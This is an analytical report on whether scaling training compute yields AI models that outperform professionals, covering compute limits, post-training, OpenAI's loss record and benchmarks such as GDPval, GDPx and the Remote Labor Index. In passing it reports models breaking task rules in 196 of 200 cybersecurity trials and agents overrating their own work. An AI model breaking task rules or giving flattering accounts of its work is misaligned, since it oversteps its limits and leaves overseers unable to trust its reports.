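xAI's models are the more direct test, because they actually passed the thousandfold mark. In the same month as Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counts among the state-of-the-art models of the period. It used about a thirteenth of Grok 3's compute.

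Grok 4's results were good but not outstanding. It did not set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's o3-pro set a record of 147.5 in June 2025, and GPT-5 set the next, 150, in August. Grok 4 was released between them. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on two sets of abstract puzzles, by 68% to 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and by about 16% to 9.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But Grok 4 cost about twice as much per task on the easier set and roughly three to five times as much on the harder one. An experimental OpenAI model had already scored nearly 80% on the easier set in December 2024, at a much higher cost.

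xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than its rivals, in which case a better project of the same size could have achieved more. But Jones's argument requires a model whose superiority investors can't miss. A tenfold advantage in compute over GPT-5 did not even make Grok 4 the obvious choice among chatbots.

### The constraints Jones listed

Jones had considered five technical obstacles: too little text, the short stretch of text a model could read at once, the difficulty of connecting enough chips, a shortage of chips, and a breakdown of the scaling laws. Of these, the shortage of chips held developers back the most.

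The supply of training text lasted longer than many people feared. Jones thought the larger model would need 10 trillion tokens, and the podcaster Dwarkesh writes in *The sample efficiency black hole* that frontier models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Developers lack examples of skilled work, so they pay specialists to write them, along with scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. Lawyers draft realistic merger documents, for instance, and consultants write up market research. Dwarkesh thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year. Epoch AI names a lack of such data as one possible reason OpenAI did not extend GPT-5's post-training further.

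Input length looked like a serious obstacle in 2020. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every other, so ten times as much text takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Researchers found more efficient ways to do this, and by 2024 Google had a model that could process a million tokens, about 500 times GPT-3's limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the innovations behind long inputs as a separate category of progress.

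Connecting the chips can't have been prohibitive at this scale, since xAI managed it.

At the start of 2025, OpenAI probably had too few chips to train a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute in three months. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that it trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The H100, the standard chip in 2025, is about three times as good, so the larger model would have needed about 800,000 H100s for three months. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips of all kinds. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. You thinks that would have been irresponsible, because OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving its users, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute.

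However, the thousandfold model is smaller than either of these. Training it takes about 15 times GPT-4's compute, or some 120,000 H100s for three months, which was roughly a quarter of what OpenAI had. Despite the shortage, the company could have trained one in 2025 by giving up other uses of the chips. Whether that was worthwhile depended on what else the chips could do.

### A cheaper way to improve a model

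Jones did not foresee that developers would find a much cheaper way to improve their models. Before September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which let them scale up reinforcement learning productively. Tripling post-training compute now improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $2 million of post-training and $200 million of pretraining, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million.

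Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In this example, pretraining could drop from $200 million to $20 million, with post-training still at $2 million. The saving varies from test to test, and Epoch AI bases the estimate on limited data.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and had both advantages. But reinforcement learning takes many trial runs in which the model generates large amounts of text, and each run is slower and more expensive with a larger model. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. OpenAI's total spending on research computing still rose, from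 about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because experiments took up more of that spending.

Post-training improved models with little compute only because developers had used so little on it before. By one estimate, they could increase its compute tenfold every four months, enough to take it from 1% of the pretraining budget to all of it in eight months. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* believed that Grok 4 had almost reached that point. If so, xAI put a large share of its extra compute into reinforcement learning after the easiest gains were gone, which may help explain why the model did not pull ahead. Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger training runs once post-training became expensive, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

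### Whether the scaling laws broke down

If the scaling laws had broken down, the loss would have stopped falling as developers added compute. Outsiders could not check whether this had happened with the leading models until November 2026, when OpenAI published its loss record as part of a proposal for common limits on AI development. The loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply in 2026.

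The flat stretch covers years when OpenAI built only one much larger model, GPT-4.5. Its loss was 0.876, 4% below GPT-4's 0.91. The 2020 scaling law gives a drop of about 5% for a threefold increase in compute, which the table above implies, and 11% for a tenfold increase, which the cost estimate implies. GPT-4.5 was therefore either close to the curve or well short of it, depending on how large it really was, but scaling had not stopped working in either case.

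Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a gradual slowdown instead.

The acceleration is too large to come from chips alone. Under the 2020 scaling law, the earlier rate corresponds to effective compute growing about 1.6-fold a year and the later rate to about 45-fold. These numbers are rough because the law's exponent comes from web text rather than code, but no company can add chips that fast. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI automating the work. Plausibly, better pretraining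 methods and new data centres accumulated while OpenAI concentrated on post-training, and in 2026 it began using them all at once. If OpenAI was catching up in this way, the steep rate should not last unless automated research becomes the main cause.

The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small, as Don't Worry About the Vase reports. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model can improve while its loss per token stays the same. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the record understates progress after GPT-4 and exaggerates the contrast with 2026. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

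The test is also limited because its text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. Adding more and better code to a model's training data will improve its performance on this test more than on legal prose, for example. The record is therefore better evidence about programming than about a wide range of economic activities.

Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that the losses are purely an artefact. Lower losses also coincided with new abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and they began to produce groundbreaking results after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the record as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining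 continues to improve.

Prominent sceptics of scaling have not claimed that the curves failed. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, who says scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who says the age of scaling ended in 2025 and research matters more again. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Sutskever's description fits 2025 fairly well, because methods mattered more than size that year, but OpenAI's pretraining results since then are evidence against it.

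### Why no released model isolates size

To learn what a thousandfold increase in size does, a researcher would train the same design on the same kind of data at several sizes and change nothing else. Brown and colleagues did this with their eight models in 2020. Companies do it privately to plan large training runs, but the products they release differ in many ways besides size.

Figures in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) show how much the other changes matter. For each model he compared the pretraining loss with a score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these values for OpenAI's models:

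| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. All of that difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from letting the models reason at length before answering. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

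GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make the fairest comparison, since neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, the larger of the two, scored 10 points higher, so additional pretraining did help considerably. It disappointed people because they compared it with reasoning models. One of these, o1, was already available and had scored more than 15 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI probably changed the data and training methods too. Separating the causes across the whole industry is harder still. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* examined 231 models and noted that they had grown and become more efficient at the same time, so raw results don't show how much each change contributed. The causes of the later acceleration are also hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that developers began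 using more inference, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning, all within a few months. Progress sped up at about that time on three of the four measures studied. The exception was a test that allows five attempts at writing code and no outside tools, a setting recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

Comparing GPT generations gives a rough idea of how much size matters. Epoch AI found dramatic gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the tests used at the time. OpenAI increased the compute about 70-fold for GPT-4, but only two- or threefold for GPT-5. Nobody can say which gain was larger because the tests differ, but a forecast based only on compute would have predicted very little improvement from GPT-5.

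It isn't clear what should count toward a model's training compute. A developer can have a large model write training data for a small one, and the small model then benefits from computation that isn't counted in its own total. Epoch AI raises this as an open question.

### Whether a thousandfold increase was enough

Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both trained with more than a thousand times GPT-3's compute, and neither clearly outperformed humans at economic work. Developers with far less compute matched or beat them. Anyone who judged Grok 4 superior to human workers would have to say much the same of GPT-5, so the thousandfold increase could not be the reason. In mid-2025, people still easily solved the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, while most AI agents struggled with them. An enlarged GPT-3, without five years of better methods, would have been weaker than Grok 3 or Grok 4.

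Measured by effective compute, an earlier model, GPT-4, was the first to pass a thousand times GPT-3. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier, which Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) also cites, GPT-4 had about 1,500 times GPT-3's effective compute when it came out in March 2023. It was a capable assistant, but it needed close supervision and could not do a job by itself, so it also fell short of the threshold.

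By the same measure, a Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026 would count as about 230,000 times the size of GPT-3. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) argues that progress on useful tasks has been closer to 4.5-fold a year, because reinforcement learning and better data improve a model's work more than they reduce its loss. At that rate, the same model would count as 2.7 million times the size of GPT-3. The lower figure is within the range that Finnveden thought would more likely than not bring near-maximum scores on his tests.

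These multiples depend heavily on the assumed rate, and a count of known inventions gives a much smaller figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, with a two- or threefold saving, and five smaller improvements with less than 1.5-fold combined. It allows another twofold for tricks that earlier research overlooked. Together, these come to at most ninefold, and the same Claude model would count as only about 3,000 times GPT-3. This estimate is probably too low, since it leaves out long inputs and most of post-training. Dwarkesh thinks better data, rather than better algorithms, drives most progress. He argues that this is why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, because competitors can copy data, but not training tricks, by querying a public model. If he is right, much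 of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from the paid work of human experts.

The 2026 models have passed a thousandfold increase in effective compute even on the lowest of these counts, though most of the Claude models among them used less than a third of the thousandfold model's raw compute. If they turn out to outperform professionals, better methods and data will have contributed more than size.

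## Models and professionals compared on set tasks

The most direct way to compare a model with a professional is to give both the same assignment and ask someone in the field whose work is better. OpenAI did this in September 2025 with GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations. Within five months, graders preferred the best model's work more than twice as often as the professional's. Researchers have since written harder tests, and the best model fails about four in five tasks on one of them.

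### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, judged from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves. The list includes lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, property managers and private detectives. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

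Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product the professional made in response, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. An expert needs about seven hours to complete a task. On average, five people reviewed each task before OpenAI accepted it.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a typical task. The model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer, and a prospective client has asked for a quote. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and produce an Excel file. A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the prices and two unlabelled files, one from the model and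 one from a professional. The grader ranks the files or calls a tie, and explains the decision in writing. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

For the first results, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks. It ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each attempt, so the quote would receive nine verdicts. Suppose four favour the model, four favour the professional and one is a tie. The model's win rate is then 44%, and its rate of wins plus ties is 56%. Epoch AI charts the win rate by default, but Brand and Burnham prefer wins plus ties, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. In this example the two sides are level when the model has 56% wins plus ties. A model with 50% would be slightly behind if there were any ties, because it would have lost half the comparisons and won fewer than half.

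The verdicts are noisy. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, while random verdicts would agree 50% of the time. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because writing style could reveal which model produced an answer. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### Scores and failures

In autumn 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI had no commercial reason to favour this result, since it sells competing models. OpenAI's own models had improved from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

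Some of this success may be due to presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons when the output was a PowerPoint file, but 14% when it was plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues note that Claude did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions. But the plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so they may simply be harder for models.

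Poor layout could also count against a model. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The model was able to find these errors, but did not do so until the researchers instructed it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares then disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

To find out how bad the failures were, the researchers asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of ratings were for unusable work, including 3% for work that would be catastrophic in practice, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the experts disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, unusable work made up no more than about 18% of its output, and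 catastrophic work about 2%.

If GPT-5.2 Pro's losses were equally bad, about one assignment in 13 would be unusable. That is a large improvement, but an employer would still want someone to check every assignment.

### What checking costs

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional saves by trying the model first. The professional reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

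T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w its win rate and H the time the professional would take alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with checking | Cost reduction with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327-fold | 0.87-fold | 0.90-fold |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
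| o3 | 35.2% | 161-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.13-fold |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90-fold | 1.12-fold | 1.18-fold |

Values below one mean the professional would have been better off working alone. GPT-5 took four or five minutes on a task that takes a person most of a day, but checking and redoing its work reduced a 90-fold speed advantage to 12%. Using the model saves time only if it succeeds on more than about 28% of attempts.

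With the same review time, a success rate of 74% gives a speed-up of about 1.8, and even a model that always succeeded would give only 3.6.

The formula understates the benefit of using GPT-5 in two ways. It assumes that every task GPT-5 loses must be redone from scratch, although much of the losing work was usable, and it ignores the time supervisors spend reviewing human work. However, it also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, which overstates the benefit.

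### Why parity on a deliverable is not parity in a job

If a model wins half its comparisons, experts like its files as much as a professional's when both work from the same complete brief. The professional who wrote the brief has already done part of the job by deciding what the client needs, which documents matter and what form the answer should take.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this help matters by removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, which cut the prompts to 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. However, graders thought that 89% of the original prompts were about as clear and detailed as real instructions. The briefs may therefore be realistic for work that a manager delegates, but someone still has to supply the context.

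In GDPval, the model also cannot talk with the client to ask which of two products they meant, show a draft or change direction after a complaint. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. GDPval includes nurses, but only their work at a computer. Its 220 assignments cover 14% of the 1,470 job tasks that O*NET lists for the chosen occupations.

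For these reasons, Brand and Burnham expect a near-perfect score to change how professionals work without replacing them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. GDPval is therefore strong evidence about quality, one of the threshold's requirements, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can work unaided.

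### Harder tests

Three newer tests remove some of these simplifications. One is GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test made up of longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% less text. This is evidence of progress between models, but without a starting score, readers cannot tell how the model compares with a professional. OpenAI also published the result to promote a new product, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

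*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test run by academics led by the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,490 tasks from more than 250 experts in 55 fields of computer-based work. The experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. An agent has up to five hours to work on a virtual computer with the relevant professional software. In most cases, a script then checks its output against the expert's. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to score anything. For example, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if it would make the tool collide with the workpiece, even if the rest is accurate.

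The researchers divided the public tasks into three levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, achieved the best overall result in their paper.

| Level | Tasks | Completed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The model completed 24% of all tasks in full. On the hardest level, no agent completed more than one task. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used specialised software.

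These percentages are not comparable with GDPval's, because a script compares the agent's output with one expert's finished project, whereas GDPval's graders choose between two attempts. A second expert might also fail some of the script's checks, so a 24% pass rate does not mean that professionals would win the other 76%.

Scores have risen since, but companies tend to quote scores that include partial credit. These are more flattering than rates of full completion but less relevant to clients, who have little use for an incomplete valuation. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, according to OpenAI's launch figures, which the software vendor Vellum reproduces. IBTimes UK reports a further gain of 5.2 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, measured with partial credit. GPT-5.5 would already have scored about 42% across the three levels with partial credit, nearly twice its rate of full completion.

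The Berkeley group does not sell models, but it wants its test to guide the field and benefits if developers adopt the test. It keeps about 90% of the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a chip and AI newsletter, released the third test, GDPx, in November 2026. *GDPx* lists 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. Models have up to eight hours per task and must find the relevant information themselves. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a simulated deal in which a private equity fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must search about 2,000 files for the facts it needs.

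Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 12%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. GPT-6 Astra had scored 9.6%, so OpenAI doubled its score with one new release.

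The scores understate what the models can do because safety filters block some requests in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and the law and finance tasks give no partial credit by default. A model that finds 19 of 20 facts in a contract may score the same as one that finds none. But Tamindir also reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, a problem that a score for completed work would not show.

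SemiAnalysis had 14 start-ups write the tasks, and according to Tamindir these companies sell training data to AI developers. If a prominent test shows that models are weak in the start-ups' specialities, developers have a reason to buy more data. This gives the start-ups an incentive to make the tasks difficult, though it doesn't make the tasks unrealistic.

### Which work a test should sample

SemiAnalysis disagrees with the designers of the other tests about which occupations matter. GDPval selects occupations by share of GDP and total wages. Agents' Last Exam uses the US government's classification of occupations but leaves out physical work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call both approaches a mistake. They expect the "first trillion dollars of AI revenue" to come from a few sectors where the most capable models earn a high return, and they exclude government, real estate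 and insurance. They argue that many tasks in the wider economy are not worth the price of the best model.

The argument for sampling more occupations is that developers already concentrate on a small part of the economy. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that mathematics and coding receive 39.7% of the effort that goes into AI tests, although related occupations account for only 3.5% of US jobs. Even GDPval covers less than 5% of occupations. The paper's alternative generates test questions for all 1,016 occupations in O*NET at a small fraction of GDPval's cost. But a language model writes most of the questions by playing the part of a worker, and Wan and colleagues concede that GDPval's tasks are better and closer to finished work.

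The choice of sample affects models' scores much more than their ranking. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on professional knowledge from 116 occupations, without web access, and found that weighting the occupations by total wages barely changed the ranking. GPT-5.4 answered 60% of the questions correctly overall, including all of those for financial managers but none for actuaries or sheet metal workers. The individual zeros mean little because each occupation had only about four questions, but scores also differed between broad occupational groups. The leading models scored around 78–80% in healthcare and about 40% in office and administrative support.

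Scores in law drop to zero on GDPx because the tasks are longer, the information is harder to find and the grading is all or nothing. The choice of occupations can't explain the low scores on GDPx, since GDPval also includes lawyers and financial analysts, and the two leading models averaged 50–55% in business and law on Agents' Last Exam, which gave partial credit.

Both sides are partly right about Jones's question. Testing whether a model is superior over a *wide* range of activities requires a broad sample, so a test that deliberately leaves out whole sectors is not enough. But whether investors will pay for a better model depends on the few fields where they expect the largest returns, and GDPx is the better guide to those.

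### Mathematics and the meaning of "wide"

Models now outperform nearly everyone in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, which completed less than a tenth of GDPx, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced problems, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's 2026 models also produced the results on open problems described earlier.

Mathematics suits models because a computer can check the answers. During reinforcement learning, a developer can therefore score millions of attempts without paying an expert to read them. Checking also helps once training is over. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

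1 − (1 − p)^n

provided the attempts are independent. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time has a better than 99% chance of finding a proof in 500 attempts, and a proof checker discards the failures at almost no cost. In GDPval, a professional spends 109 minutes on each review. At the same 1% success rate, finding one good report would take an average of 100 reviews, or about 180 hours of work.

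Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics than in accounting, because a mathematician needs only one valid proof, while an accountant who keeps filing wrong tax returns loses clients.

Models can still do poorly on tasks with checkable answers. Every task in Agents' Last Exam has a defined check, yet two leading models averaged between 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues think one cause is that developers train models far more on tasks close to programming than on specialised professional work. Performance seems to depend on whether developers had plenty of examples and easy-to-run checks during training.

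This makes the word "wide" in Jones's threshold harder to apply. The same methods improve a model in mathematics, competitive programming and formal logic, though these may be listed as separate fields. Success in ten such fields is weaker evidence of breadth than success in three that have little in common, such as mathematics, contract law and teaching.

The range can widen if more professional work becomes checkable. Sun and colleagues hope for this, arguing that progress speeds up once a field has a trusted automatic test. Their rules for admitting tasks suggest that the widening might stop at work a script cannot check. They accept a request to reproduce an existing computer game, because a script can compare the copy with the original, but reject a request to design a new one, because no script can measure its quality.

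## Models tested on long projects and whole jobs

Much of what clients buy from freelancers, such as a logo, a floor plan or a one-minute advertisement, has no correct answer for a script to check. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects and had people judge the results. The best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the best model had reached 41.3%.

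### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses finished projects collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The researchers started with 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and the time and price the freelancer reported. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour, while the median was 11.5 hours and $200. The human standard is therefore competent work at a modest rate, whereas GDPval's professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. But the average RLI project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task.

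The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking.

Three evaluators independently compare the agent's files with the freelancer's. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well, and the majority verdict stands. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because when only 2.5% of projects pass, evaluators who passed work at random at that rate would agree about 95% of the time.

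Nobody has reported how often a second freelancer would pass the same test. Some would certainly fail, so an agent could be as good as a human without scoring 100%. The agent gets no comments from the client, although real clients often ask for changes to a draft.

At launch, the leading agent, Manus, completed six of 240 projects acceptably, and GPT-5 completed four. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the failed projects, including drawings and 3D models that looked like a child's work, and missing or unfinished material in 36%. Other agents delivered corrupt files, or a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

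By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Some of that improvement came from a better set-up, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5.

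Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November 2026 scores in a table. Scale Labs normally organises the human judging, and the robotics result is the only one in the table that Anthropic labels as run internally.

| Model | Scores published | Automation rate | Projects accepted out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
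| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score. It matched a paid freelancer on 99 varied projects, which clearly makes it a challenger to human workers, unlike the agents tested a year earlier. It still fell short on the other 141, and a client has to open the files to tell which projects are which.

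That takes some skill. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the image was supposed to show was misshapen and untextured. In another project, Fable 5 had to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone. Its ring looked much better than those of earlier models at first, but a closer look showed problems with the prongs that held the stone.

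Failed projects also raise the cost of each successful one. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 limit on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with $633 for the average freelancer. It actually spent less, because the researchers chose a limit that most projects would not reach. At a 41.3% success rate, using the full $150 on every project would bring the cost to about $360 per accepted project, plus the time someone spends sorting the good work from the bad.

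### How errors accumulate

Long projects are harder than a series of short ones because later steps depend on earlier ones. A wrong measurement in a floor plan also spoils the furniture layout and the images. Suppose a project has n dependent steps, the agent completes each correctly with probability p, and it never repairs a mistake. The chance that the whole project succeeds is

pⁿ

This formula gives the earlier figure of 37% for 100 steps at 99% each. At that reliability, the chance of success falls below half after 69 steps. If the agent improves to 99.9% per step, it completes the 100-step project 90% of the time, and its chance of success doesn't fall below half until about 690 steps. A new model can therefore score only slightly better on a test of single steps and still be able to take on projects ten times as long.

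Error correction changes the figures just as much. If the agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do damage, the chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step project without a mistake. If it catches and fixes half its mistakes, its chance of success rises to 61%, and if it fixes nine in ten, to 90%. People also make plenty of mistakes on long projects, and they catch them by rereading their drafts, running their programs and asking colleagues to check their work.

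The Center for AI Safety improved agents' results in its mid-2026 tests by adding a simple form of error correction. Agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so a separate agent played a demanding client, opened the files and listed faults for the first agent to fix.

However, an AI critic can also miss flaws. The researchers built an automated judge, adjusted it until it passed about the same share of older models' work as human evaluators did, and then applied it to two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.3%. Even if it accepted everything that people accepted, nearly two thirds of the work it passed was unacceptable. It also accepted more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's work as people did. The researchers say this is because judging a project properly requires using professional software competently, which is one of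 the skills the agents lack.

The formulas also assume that mistakes are independent and happen one step at a time. An agent that misunderstands the brief may carry out every later step perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. If it does this on one project in five, it can't succeed on more than 80% of projects, however carefully it checks its later work. Misunderstood tasks and badly chosen approaches caused most of the failures that Sun and colleagues examined in Agents' Last Exam, so this limit probably matters in practice.

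Repeating a task shows how consistent a model is. In a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. One question asks for California Medicaid's spending on medical transport, from the programme's expenditure reports. If every question were equally hard, this result would mean 91% accuracy per attempt. More likely, the model nearly always gets some questions right and often fails on others. That would be better for an employer who can identify the difficult questions, because failures on the same kind of work are easier to plan around than random ones.

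### METR's time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability to do long tasks as a single number, the time horizon. It takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people need for each. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks, records success or failure, and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It refers to human working time, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes, or might run for days.

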